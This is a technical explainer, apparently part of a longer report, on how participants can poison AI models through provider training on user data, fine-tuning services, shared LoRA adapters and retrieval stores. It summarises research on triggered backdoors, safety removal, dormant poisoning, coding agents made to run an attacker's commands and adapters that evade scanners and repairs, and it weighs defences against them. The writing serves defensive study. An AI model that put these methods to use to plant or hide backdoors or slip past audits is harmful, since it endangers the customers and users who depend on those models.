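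| Provider | Consumer accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI may train on chats unless the user opts out. It excludes temporary chats. | OpenAI does not train on business data by default, but organisations can opt in. |
| Anthropic | Anthropic may train on chats if the user allows it or if its safety systems flag them. It may also train on conversations that users rate. It excludes incognito chats. | Anthropic does not train on business data by default, but may use conversations that users rate or choose to share. |
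| Google | Google trains on chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on. If it is off, Google may still use feedback and the previous 24 hours of chats sent with it. It excludes temporary chats. | Google does not train on business data without permission, and does not use ratings to train the models behind Workspace's AI features. |

These terms protect customers reasonably well if they want to keep their data private. They offer much less protection against someone who wants a model to learn from their data, because that person can agree to share it. OpenAI lets organisations share feedback, test data, fine-tuning data, and API requests and responses, and uses this material to inform future training. A hostile business customer could opt in, or open consumer accounts and leave the default settings unchanged.

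A business customer's own contract doesn't prevent this either. The hospital can forbid its provider to train on its records, but the model it uses may still have been trained on other people's chats, and those chats can expose the hospital to poisoning.

Some privacy measures may also make attackers harder to trace. Anthropic removes the link between a rating and the user's account before it uses the rating. This protects honest users' privacy, but a provider that no longer knows which account sent each rating can't limit the number of ratings per account or later remove an attacker's ratings. The provider could apply the limit before removing the link, or replace each account name with a code that still shows which ratings came from the same account.

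Poisoned data can also remain available for years. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company keeps data for five years when consumers allow it to train on their chats, and keeps ratings for the same period. A false rating that nobody notices could therefore be used to train several successive models.

### What a fixed model gives up

A provider could close this route permanently by never training any version on participants' data, but then the model couldn't learn from its users. If a doctor at the hospital corrected a mistake, the model would make the same mistake for the next doctor, and the provider would have to learn of the problem some other way. OpenAI says that training on real conversations is one way it makes ChatGPT more accurate and safer, so a provider that gave up such training might fall behind its competitors.

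Providers can still use feedback without training on it. Google uses ratings from Workspace to measure satisfaction, find bugs and improve safety features. Using feedback this way doesn't strictly satisfy non-interference, because many false complaints could lead staff to change something other customers rely on. But an attacker would have to mislead the people who review the feedback, which is harder than getting a false rating into an automatic training process.

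The provider can also pay experts to write and check training data, although they will miss some of the problems that users encounter. Customers can put their own documents into the model's input, as long as the provider keeps each customer's documents separate. None of this makes the weights reflect a customer's work, so customers who want that usually ask the provider to fine-tune a version for them.

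## Fine-tuning services that train on customers' data

A fine-tuning service gives a customer a model adapted to its work without changing the model everyone else uses. The customer uploads a file of examples, usually questions paired with the answers it wants. The provider trains on that file, starting from the common base model, and keeps the result as a private copy or an adapter. It then hosts the fine-tuned model, and the customer sends it requests as it would to any other model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) review the attacks on this arrangement and reproduce several of them in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*.

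A fine-tuning service trains a separate copy of the model for each customer, so a hospital's file cannot change the answers an insurer gets. But the hospital's copy learns from whatever its file contains, and two kinds of attacker can exploit this. A hostile customer uploads harmful examples to change its own copy. A hostile contributor attacks without using the service, by putting poisoned examples into a dataset that an honest customer later uploads.

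Data isolation confines a hostile customer's changes to that customer's copy of the model and the people who use it. It does not protect customers from a contributor who poisons their data, because they own that data and have asked the provider to train on it.

### Customers who remove their own copy's safety training

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a customer can undo much of this training by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. Li and colleagues cite an explanation from Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal begins. Further into the answer, a safety-trained model is about as likely to continue with harmful text as one without safety training, so fine-tuning only has to change how the answer opens.

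Customers can also weaken a model's safety by accident. In other experiments by Qi and colleagues, models became noticeably less safe after training on data that looked harmless. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on genuine notes should then retest whether the model refuses harmful requests.

If the medical-device supplier tuned a copy this way and built a patient helpline on it, its users would be exposed, probably without knowing that anyone had changed the model. The provider could end the problem by deleting the copy, without retraining anything that other customers use.

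Providers can check the uploaded file for harmful examples, but researchers have defeated screening that judges examples one at a time. Other defences change the training. One limits how much fine-tuning can change the first tokens of the model's responses, though according to Li and colleagues it works poorly when the examples are openly harmful. Another, Vaccine, trains the model before any customer fine-tunes it, teaching it to stay safe while its internal values are deliberately disturbed. Vaccine and related methods gave worse protection as the share of harmful examples grew, and they depend on carefully chosen settings.

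BackdoorAlign suits a hosted service better. The provider adds a few examples of safe refusals to the customer's file, each starting with a secret string, and later puts the same string in front of every request. The model learns to associate the string with safe behaviour, so the string acts as a protective backdoor. Eleven examples restored safety to nearly its original level with almost no loss on the customer's task. The method works only while the provider controls both the training and the requests, so it would not help with a model that the customer can download.

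Li and colleagues tested an attack meant to get a tuned model past a safety check. The training file had 440 examples, 20 of which taught the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They sent each tuned model 50 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and then tried to repair the models by training them on 50 examples of refusals.

| Model | Complied without the trigger | Complied with the trigger | Complied with the trigger after the repair |
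|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, pretrained only | 78% | 84% | 86% |
| Llama, 3 billion, pretrained only | 10% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama, 3 billion, instruction-tuned | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, pretrained only | 0% | 64% | 72% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 0% | 56% | 6% |

Three of the five models would have passed a test that left out the trigger. The repair worked on only one of them, and it made the 3-billion-parameter pretrained Llama comply with every harmful request even without the trigger. The small increases after repair mean little, since each request accounts for two percentage points. The researchers also counted any answer without refusal words as compliance, so some of these answers may have been useless. A provider can't assume a repair that works on one model will work on the next.

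### Poison in a dataset that an honest customer uploads

Many customers get some of their training examples from public datasets or vendors, so someone who contributes to a popular dataset may reach many unrelated customers. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) measured what a contributor could achieve with ten poisoned examples among a thousand clean ones.

The aim was to make the model include a chosen word in its answers to one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title. The task itself prompted the behaviour, so no separate trigger was needed. In the hospital's case, the model might name the supplier's pump in patient leaflets but otherwise behave normally.

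The team took 50 honest examples from each of 20 tasks and added ten poisoned examples of a different task. With these they tuned 12 open models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They tried 16 versions of the attack on each model. The versions differed in three ways:

- The planted word was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name.
- The attacker wanted either one fixed word or any member of a category, such as any country in Central America.
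- Each poisoned example contained the planted content once or five times.

On the poem task, the planted content appeared in 38.8% of answers on average across all models and versions. The most effective version for each model exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12 models and reached 91.5% on one. Larger models were not consistently safer or more vulnerable. Using five mentions in each poisoned example instead of one roughly doubled the success rate. The success rate fell from 34% when the task called for 100-word answers to 12% when it called for 1,000-word answers.

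Ordinary testing would probably miss the change. The planted content appeared in 0.47% of answers to other tasks on average, although one combination reached 6.6%. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point.

These results show that the attack is possible, but they probably overstate the danger to customers who tune a model for a task they care about. The honest data contained no examples of the targeted task, so the models could learn it only from the ten poisoned examples. A hospital that wanted a model to write leaflets would include many honest leaflets, and the model would learn from each of them to write one without naming the pump. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, by contrast, clean text almost never contained the trigger, so it could not counteract the poisoned text. Sun and colleagues also trained for six passes over the data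 to let the effect show fully, and they counted a single appearance of the word as a success, although a leaflet that mentions a pump once may not influence anyone.

The hospital may be more exposed on tasks it didn't think about. A large public dataset covers many tasks, and a customer who downloads it for one task also trains on the rest.

Tying the planted behaviour to one subject also seems to help the attacker. Li and colleagues tried two earlier attacks on three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using a public set of 52,000 examples:

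- AutoPoison tried to make the models mention a fast-food brand whatever the question. With 10% of the data poisoned, the brand appeared in only 4.0% to 7.4% of answers.
- Virtual Prompt Injection tried to make them add a harmless line of code to answers about one programming language. With 1% poisoned, they did so in 64% to 72% of answers, and in at most 1.5% of answers about comparable subjects.

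The two attacks had different goals, so comparing them doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of a narrow subject. AutoPoison did much better at a broader goal, making the models refuse about a quarter of ordinary requests.

Attackers don't always get the change they want. In a further test of Virtual Prompt Injection, the poisoned examples were meant to make the models write negatively about a named politician, but the models became more positive, with 69% to 71% of their answers favourable and none negative. Li and colleagues suspect that the newer model they used to write the poisoned examples, or to judge the answers, treated tone differently from the one in the original study. They still count the result as evidence that the attack steers opinion, which is fair, although in this test it did not steer opinion in the intended direction.

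A provider can make this kind of poisoning harder without finding the poisoned examples. Fine-tuning usually scores the model only on how well it predicts the answers in the file. Sun and colleagues found that also scoring it on how well it predicts the questions substantially reduced the attack's success. A provider could easily adopt this if the tuned models remained as useful to customers.

### Comparing the tuned model with its base

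A customer who suspects a dataset has an advantage over someone checking a pretrained model, because the version from before the suspect training still exists. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses that earlier version to look for planted content when the auditor knows neither the task nor the words. All three researchers also worked on the poisoning benchmark, and most of the audit's tests use the type of attack in that benchmark.

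The audit begins by finding the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The base model writes a short continuation for each of a set of prompts. Both models then read the same text, and at each position the auditor compares the probabilities they give to the next token. If p is the tuned model's set of probabilities and q is the base model's, the difference is

D = ½ × KL(p ‖ m) + ½ × KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

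D is zero when the two models make identical predictions and log 2 (about 0.69) when no token is possible under both. The auditor averages D over the positions and prompts for each task, then keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

Fine-tuning on clean data changes predictions too, so a high average isn't evidence of poisoning. The auditor collects full answers from both models on those three tasks and looks for words or short phrases that recur in the tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. They must also be absent from the prompt, so that the audit doesn't flag a model for repeating the question. If any such word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers to a task, the audit reports the model as poisoned.

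Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models, built from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples per thousand honest ones. Detection improved as the attacks became more effective, and the method raised few false alarms on models tuned with clean data. The auditor did not need the training file or the weights. Comparing the models' predictions located the targeted task at least as well as reading their internal values.

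With a 60% threshold, the audit would miss an attack that succeeded in 38.8% of answers, the average in *PoisonForge*. It could also miss a stronger attack that spread its mentions across the members of a category. Suppose a model named one of the seven countries of Central America in 90% of its poems and chose among them equally. Each country would appear in about 13% of poems, well below the threshold. An auditor could lower the threshold or group related words, at the risk of flagging more unpoisoned models.

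The list of tasks also has to include the targeted one. Sun and colleagues used 141 general tasks, which are unlikely to cover a hospital's discharge letters. This is less of a problem for a customer than for an outside auditor, because the hospital knows which tasks it uses and can add them. The hospital would also need access to the base model and to at least the five most likely next tokens from each model. A provider already has all of this and could run the audit for its customers.

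### Coding agents that run a planted command

Poisoned training can do more direct harm when the tuned model is a coding agent, because the software around it carries out its commands. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues described for Microsoft how poisoned datasets and checkpoints could lead such agents to run an attacker's code. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, which developers often publish for others to use.

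*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include three of the Microsoft researchers, assumes an attacker with more control than a dataset contributor. The attacker trains an open model, publishes it as an improved version for coding, and waits for people to adopt it. When an agent using the model encounters a trigger in material it reads while working, such as a file, it issues a command that deletes the user's files, leaks what the user types at the command line, or lets the attacker connect to the computer.

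The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on about 2,400 honest coding tasks plus varying amounts of poisoned data. They tested the models on tasks similar to the training data and on five well-known software projects that were not part of it.

| Poisoned examples per 100 honest ones | Attack success on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 0% |
| 25 | 32.7% to 63.4% |
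| 50 | 84.1% to 94.8% |

The ranges cover both models and all three kinds of harm, except that the row for 10 or fewer comes only from tests of the leak of typed commands. On tasks like those in training, the attack already succeeded at least 85.9% of the time with 25 poisoned examples per 100 honest ones. Someone who tested the backdoor only on such tasks would therefore overestimate how well it worked on others. At the two higher poison rates, the models issued the command without the cue in only one of the 12 combinations, and in that one they did so in 5% of trials.

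These figures are fairly reassuring about dataset contributors. Ten poisoned examples per hundred honest ones, which would be about 240 here, achieved nothing on unfamiliar code, though Souly and colleagues found that a similar number, 250 documents, was enough to make models produce gibberish. A contributor would struggle to supply a quarter as much data as everyone else combined without the customer noticing. However, Li and colleagues describe earlier studies in which a very small share of poisoned data was enough to control an agent. Those studies mostly used shorter tasks and models that didn't write out long reasoning as current ones do, which may explain the difference, but they are still a reason not to treat 10% as a safe level.

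The results are more worrying for customers who start from a published checkpoint, because the attacker can use as much poisoned data as they like. Poisoning initially made both models worse at coding, so Syros and colleagues briefly trained them with reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. The table gives average scores, in percent, on two coding benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Clean model | After poisoning | After further training |
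|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

The further training left the backdoor in place. The attack success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2% on the smaller model and stayed at about 84% on the larger one.

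Syros and colleagues point out that a poisoned model can score higher than the clean one, which would give people a reason to choose it. This happened in one of the four comparisons, or in two if runs that exceeded the time limit are left out. The clean models didn't receive the extra training, so the gain isn't evidence that poisoning improves a model, but someone choosing a model by its published score would see only the score.

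Changing the surrounding software made the attack less successful but didn't reliably stop it. With the same poisoned models, the attack succeeded 97% and 91% of the time in the coding tool used to create the training data, 74% and 77% in a second tool, and 37.3% and 63% in a third.

### Poison that waits for the customer to fine-tune

In dormant poisoning, an attacker alters a model before releasing it so that it behaves safely at first and becomes harmful only after someone fine-tunes it. A customer who tests the base model before tuning it would therefore see safe behaviour and might reasonably trust it. Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as a set of maths problems, can still trigger the harmful behaviour. The attacker prepares the model by simulating the kind of fine-tuning that customers are likely to do.

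Gloaguen and colleagues first demonstrated this for text answers. According to Li and colleagues, Gloaguen's team tested models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the attack was much less successful when the customer's task conflicted with the hidden behaviour. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to agents of up to 8 billion parameters, including some that work from images of a screen. An activated agent might send a user's private details to a stranger while emailing a schedule. The same harmless training could activate several harmful behaviours hidden in one model, and the harm extended to actions that the attacker had not specifically trained.

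After ordinary fine-tuning, the worst-affected agent took harmful actions 93.9% of the time, and the worst-affected language model gave harmful answers 92.5% of the time. If a fine-tuning service adopted such a model, isolating customers from one another would not protect them, because each customer would activate the poison in their private copy by training it on their own clean data.

Lee and colleagues propose a defence that relies on the attacker's need for secrecy. The released model has to behave safely, so the person tuning it can record its safe responses to a set of harmful requests and use them as a reference. The model also rewrites each harmful request as a harmless one on the same subject, for example by changing a request to install software from an untrusted link into a request to open the official download page.

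Before each training step, the method calculates what the model would look like afterwards. Let L(θ, x) be the loss of the recorded safe response when a model with weights θ receives the request x. A higher loss means that the response has become less likely. If θ₀ is the released model and θ′ is the model after the proposed step, the method adds a penalty when either of these is true:

L(θ′, harmful request) > L(θ₀, harmful request)

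L(θ′, harmless version) < L(θ₀, harmless version)

The condition on harmful requests detects a training step that weakens a refusal, and the condition on harmless versions detects one that would make the model refuse harmless requests. If neither condition applies, training continues as usual, which helps the model learn the customer's task.

This defence reduced the rate of harmful actions by agents to at most 14.2% and the rate of harmful answers from language models to at most 2.0%. The rate for agents is still about one in seven, which is far too high for an agent with access to private records. A fine-tuning provider is well placed to use the method because it runs the training, but it would have to do extra computation at every step.

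The method also protects only against behaviour that the released model avoids when someone asks for it directly, such as fraud and theft of personal data. It probably wouldn't protect against a dormant preference for the device supplier's products, because models don't refuse to recommend products such as pumps.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the service through which customers could start their own fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of products due for retirement, sets out the timetable:

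| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

The notice gives no reason for the closure, so it is not evidence that OpenAI considered the service unsafe.

Existing tuned models stay available until OpenAI retires the base models under them. This has already happened to some customers, as the company scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to shut down on 23 October 2026. A customer who unknowingly trained on a poisoned dataset could therefore keep using the affected model for some time after the service stops taking new jobs. Retiring the base model removes the tuned model but not the dataset, which remains on the customer's own computers. If the customer uses the same file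 to tune a replacement elsewhere, the new model will be trained on the same poisoned data.

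## Adapters supplied by other users

A customer that doesn't want to fine-tune a model can load an adapter that someone else has trained. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters and that users often deploy them after only a quick check. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that no official body vets adapters and that users have few ways to check who made one.

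The hostile medical-device supplier could therefore publish a useful adapter for answering medical questions and wait for the hospital to adopt it. The supplier would control all the training, whereas someone who contributes to a public dataset controls only a few examples. The Safetensors file format wouldn't protect the hospital, because it only stops a model file from running commands, and a backdoor is in the weights.

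### How an adapter changes a model

A language model contains many large grids of weights, called matrices. If W is one of these matrices and x is the list of numbers entering it, the output is Wx. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices, A and B. The model then uses

W′ = W + BA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. Whoever trains the adapter chooses r, the rank.

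Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16. W contains 16,777,216 numbers. A and B contain 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the size of W. The low rank also limits how complicated the change can be, because A reduces every input to 16 numbers and B computes its output from only those.

### Many adapters on one base model

A server can keep one copy of W in memory and store many adapters beside it. If the hospital's request x₁ uses one adapter and the insurer's request x₂ uses another, the server calculates

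hospital: Wx₁ + B₁(A₁x₁)

insurer: Wx₂ + B₂(A₂x₂)

The provider can multiply by W for both requests in a single batch, then add each request's own correction. In the example above, computing Wx takes 16.8 million multiplications and the correction takes 131,072, so the provider can offer many customised models with little more computation than one would need.

The server doesn't use the insurer's adapter when it computes the hospital's answers. A hostile adapter can therefore change answers only for customers who select it and for people who use the services those customers build. This holds only if the server applies the right adapter to each request and stores each adapter's results separately. A semantic cache that ignored adapters could save an answer produced with a hostile adapter and return it to a customer who had never loaded that adapter.

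The provider can remove a hostile adapter by deleting its file, which leaves the base model unchanged.

### Merging adapters

People also merge adapters to combine their skills. In the simplest case the merged model uses

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

and the person who made it can publish the result as one adapter or as a complete model. Anyone who downloads the merged version is exposed to every adapter that went into it, perhaps without knowing what they were. Deleting the original hostile file does nothing for these users.

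The LoRATK attack merges a hostile adapter with a useful one. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The hostile adapter changes only the feed-forward part, so it can be merged with a useful adapter that changes only the attention part without either overwriting the other. An attacker can train the hostile adapter once and merge it with any number of popular ones.

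Li and colleagues tested LoRATK on two models with two kinds of trigger, using 99 harmful requests. They measured task performance on 3,270 questions from a standard question-answering test.

| Model and trigger | Refusals before merging | Refusals after merging | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters, combined trigger | 99.0% | 9.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% |
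| Qwen, 4 billion, several triggers | 98.0% | 10.1% | 73.4% | 72.4% |
| Llama, 3 billion, combined trigger | 2.0% | 5.1% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama, 3 billion, several triggers | 0% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 72.1% |

The Qwen results are alarming because someone who checked only the task score would have seen a difference of about one point. The Llama results are weak evidence about the attack because that model hardly refused anything beforehand, so its attack success rate of 95% to 96% mostly reflects how it already behaved. Its low initial refusal rate is odd, since the same model refused 82% of harmful requests in another of Li and colleagues' tests. The prompts or the setup may explain the difference.

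Li and colleagues also don't report how often the merged Qwen model refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger. Their test shows that merging can remove a model's safety training, but not that someone testing refusals would miss the change.

An attacker can also corrupt a popular adapter. Chen and colleagues did this with six public adapters, including one for medical questions, without access to their training data. Their method, CBA, combines a poisoned adapter with the original and keeps the original's weights where they matter most for its normal task. The attacker can then publish the combined adapter, which does the same job as the original. On four of the six adapters, the backdoor activated by accident 50% to 70% less often than with earlier methods.

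### What the backdoor learns to recognise

Lelle studied an adapter that classified users' prompts as harmless or as prompt injections. The attacker wanted it to pass any injection that followed a certain phrase, which cited an RFC (one of the numbered internet standards). The base model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the training set had 546 honest examples.

The attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with 10 poisoned examples, 31% on average with 15, 73% with 20, and 100% with 25. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95% throughout. The attack needed fewer poisoned examples on a model with 7 billion parameters, where 15 were enough for a 96% success rate.

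These small numbers matter mostly when an honest publisher trains on a contaminated dataset, since a hostile publisher can add as much poisoned data as it wants.

The backdoor generalised beyond the exact phrase. After training on 50 poisoned examples, the adapter reacted to citations of other RFCs 96% of the time, but to similarly worded citations of other technical standards only 17% of the time, so it had apparently learned to respond to "RFC". A small Llama model that Lelle trained on the same data responded instead to the word "per" at the start of the phrase, and reacted to 90% of prompts that began with that word. A second trigger, worded as an administrator's authorisation, worked 79% of the time on average and generalised only to close variants.

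This makes adapters harder to test. A tester who tries a range of official-sounding citations could miss a backdoor that responds only to RFCs, and can't predict which part of a phrase a given model will learn to respond to.

The adapter's rank also affected the attack's success. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32, with almost no difference in ordinary accuracy. A hub could require low ranks, but an attacker could probably compensate by using more poisoned examples.

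### An image adapter with an everyday trigger

Adapters are especially popular for image generators, and a single one can be downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an adapter that lets the generator draw cars normally but makes it draw something else, such as a cat, when the user asks for a "cool car". The attack, MasqLoRA, succeeded 99.8% of the time on one version of the Stable Diffusion image generator, and ordinary pictures of cars were nearly as good as those made with a clean adapter.

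Simply training an adapter on poisoned pictures succeeded only 5.4% of the time. The model represents "car" and the trigger phrase "cool car" almost identically, so the clean and poisoned examples pulled the adapter in opposite directions. MasqLoRA avoids this conflict by changing how the model represents the trigger phrase, so that it takes on the meaning of the attacker's subject.

Users can easily type an everyday trigger like this by accident. In another version, the adapter imitated an artistic style and produced violent or sexual images when the user also asked for high quality. The attack worked 75% to 88% of the time, depending on the style and the type of content.

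People who generate images often load several adapters at once. With four MasqLoRA adapters loaded, the object version of the attack still succeeded 91.6% of the time, although ordinary images matched their prompts less well. The style version's success rate fell from 81.4% to 65.5%.

### Checking an adapter before use

A hospital that downloads an adapter can run it and examine its behaviour, or examine its weights without running it.

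Lelle's behavioural test puts each of about 20 phrases in front of known prompt injections and records how often the adapter lets them through. If r_p is that rate for phrase p, the test calculates the average rate and

gap = highest r_p − average r_p

A large gap means that one phrase has an unusual effect. A high average means that many do. Either result is suspicious.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) looks for backdoors by comparing an adapted model's outputs with those of its base. Both models process six example tasks, and a script lists the tokens that the adapter makes more likely. Another language model reads this list with a short description of the adapter's intended changes and flags anything the description doesn't cover. It flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters, which made a model with 270 million parameters write code that contacted the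 wrong web address. The test doesn't use the trigger, so it presumably works because the planted address becomes slightly more likely even in ordinary tasks. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method.

For inspecting weights, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, measure the shape of the update BA. An update of rank r can push the model's internal values in at most r independent directions. Its singular values, σ₁ to σ_r, measure the strength of the push in each direction, with the largest first. One of the detector's measurements is

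E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_r)

E is 0.0625 for 16 equal values and close to 1 when one direction dominates. The idea is that a backdoor is a simple rule, so it should concentrate the update in fewer directions. The detector takes five measurements from each of four attention matrices in one layer and learns from labelled examples which combinations indicate a backdoor.

Lelle also tried a simpler weight test, which measures how much the size of the update varies across the model's matrices.

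| Check | Backdoored adapters detected | False alarms on clean adapters | Tested on attackers who knew the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, with phrases close to the trigger (Lelle) | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 | No |
| Behaviour, with no phrases close to the trigger (Lelle) | 25 or 26 of 30 | 0 of 4 | No |
| Weights, variation in size (Lelle) | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 | No |
| Weights, 20 measurements (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 50 of 50 in each of three model families | 0 of 50 in each | No |

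Lelle's four clean adapters are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Lelle also set each alarm threshold at the highest score among those four, so none of them could cause a false alarm. With the same thresholds, the behavioural test caught all the poisoned adapters that Lelle tried on two other base models. The test did much worse on the administrator trigger when none of the test phrases resembled that trigger. The clean adapter then had a larger gap than two of the three poisoned ones.

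The weight tests are less reliable than their scores suggest. Lelle's test worked perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but on the 7-billion-parameter model a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The threshold also depends on the rank. A threshold set for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. When Bulut gave the reviewing model a summary of the weights instead of the outputs, the model found none of the 48 backdoored adapters.

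Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained and tested their detector on the same two triggers, so their perfect score doesn't show that it would recognise an unfamiliar backdoor. Lelle found that measures of concentration like E were nearly useless on a different set of adapters. The detector also examines only attention matrices, while LoRATK's hostile adapter changes only feed-forward ones, so it could not detect the backdoor in a LoRATK merge unless its developers extended it.

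Li and colleagues report that PEFTGuard, an earlier scanner, was almost perfectly accurate on its developers' own collection of 13,300 adapters but detected none of the adapters made with CBA. CBA spreads the poison among weights that matter little to the normal task, which seems to remove the pattern PEFTGuard had learned.

Comparing outputs looks like a good starting point for a customer. It caught most of the backdoored adapters without anyone having to guess the trigger, and the hospital can run it on its own tasks. But the model was tiny and the backdoor had an obvious effect. A slight preference for the supplier's pump would be harder to distinguish from what a medical adapter is meant to learn.

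### Steering a suspect adapter

A customer that wants to keep using a suspect adapter can try to correct its effects while it runs. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, do this using the model's refusal direction, which they calculate at each layer as

(average internal values on harmful requests) − (average internal values on harmless requests)

They found that backdoored adapters turned this direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter did. LoRA-Patch pushes it back. In each of the last eight layers, it replaces the internal values h with

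h + 1.1b + 0.6o

where b is the base model's refusal direction and o is the part of the adapted model's direction at right angles to b, both scaled to length 1. The weights of the base model and the adapter don't change. On a shared server, the provider could apply the correction only to requests that use the suspect adapter.

The table gives the average attack success rate over five kinds of backdoor, all meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

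| Model | Adapters for maths problems | Adapters for common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 76.8% before, 39.0% after | 73.5% before, 42.0% after |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 73.7% before, 40.2% after | 75.4% before, 60.4% after |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 78.2% before, 50.1% after | 78.6% before, 71.1% after |

LoRA-Patch improves on three older repair methods, which achieved almost nothing on the maths adapters, but an attack that still works 39% of the time is a serious problem. LoRA-Patch doesn't classify adapters as hostile or clean, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate. The comparable measure is the harm it does to clean adapters, whose maths accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

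Huo and colleagues did test an attacker who knew the defence, which makes their results more informative than those of the scanners. This attacker trained the adapter to keep the base model's refusal direction. LoRA-Patch reduced attack success by an average of 55.6% in relative terms against ordinary attackers, but by only 21.5% against this one. With one common type of backdoor, this attacker succeeded 61% of the time after the correction, compared with 21% for ordinary attackers.

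The method also works only if the backdoor is related to refusals. It probably wouldn't correct an adapter that recommends the supplier's pump or writes code that contacts the wrong address, because a model has no reason to refuse requests for pump recommendations or code.

### Hostile adapters outside the laboratory

Researchers made all the backdoored adapters in these experiments. Chen and colleagues came closest to real conditions by adding backdoors to adapters that other people had published. The results show what a hostile adapter can do, but not how many are in circulation. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face used hostile uploads that ran code on the company's machines, not backdoors in an adapter's weights.

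A lack of complaints would be weak evidence that public adapters are safe, since a backdoor with a rare trigger may never activate where anyone notices. Scanning a whole hub wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose 100 of 200,000 adapters were hostile, and a scanner caught all of them with a false-alarm rate of only 1%. It would also flag 1,999 clean adapters, so someone would have to investigate about 20 clean adapters for each hostile one.

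Providers can prepare for hostile adapters without knowing how common they are. A provider that records which adapter each request used, and which adapters went into each merged one, can find the affected customers when a hostile adapter is discovered, and withdraw it along with every merged adapter that includes it. The hospital can avoid most of the risk by loading only adapters that it or its provider has trained, as long as their training data is sound.

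## Planted documents in a shared retrieval store

A hospital that refuses other people's adapters can still give a model current knowledge through a retrieval store of manuals, guidelines and product notices, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). New documents take effect at once, which helps attackers as well as customers. If the hostile medical-device supplier adds a false manual to a shared library, the next person who asks about that device may get an answer based on it.

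### From a question to an answer

The service first splits its documents into passages. An embedding model, like the one in a semantic cache, turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector. Texts with related meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the service takes four steps:

1. It turns the question into a vector too.
2. It calculates how similar that vector is to the vector of each passage.
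3. It fetches the k most similar passages, where k is often 5 or 10.
4. It gives the model the question and those passages, and tells it to answer from them.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If a question about a pump has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and a page of the pump's manual has (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.96. A page about parking with the vector (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0, so the service would fetch the manual page.

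Participants can still influence a model with fixed weights by planting documents, because the documents change the model's input. Customers also want the model to rely on retrieved documents, since a retrieval store is meant to supply facts that the model lacks or gets wrong.

### Two conditions for a planted text

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025, described the attack that most later work builds on. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the store, but can't read the other documents or send requests to the model.

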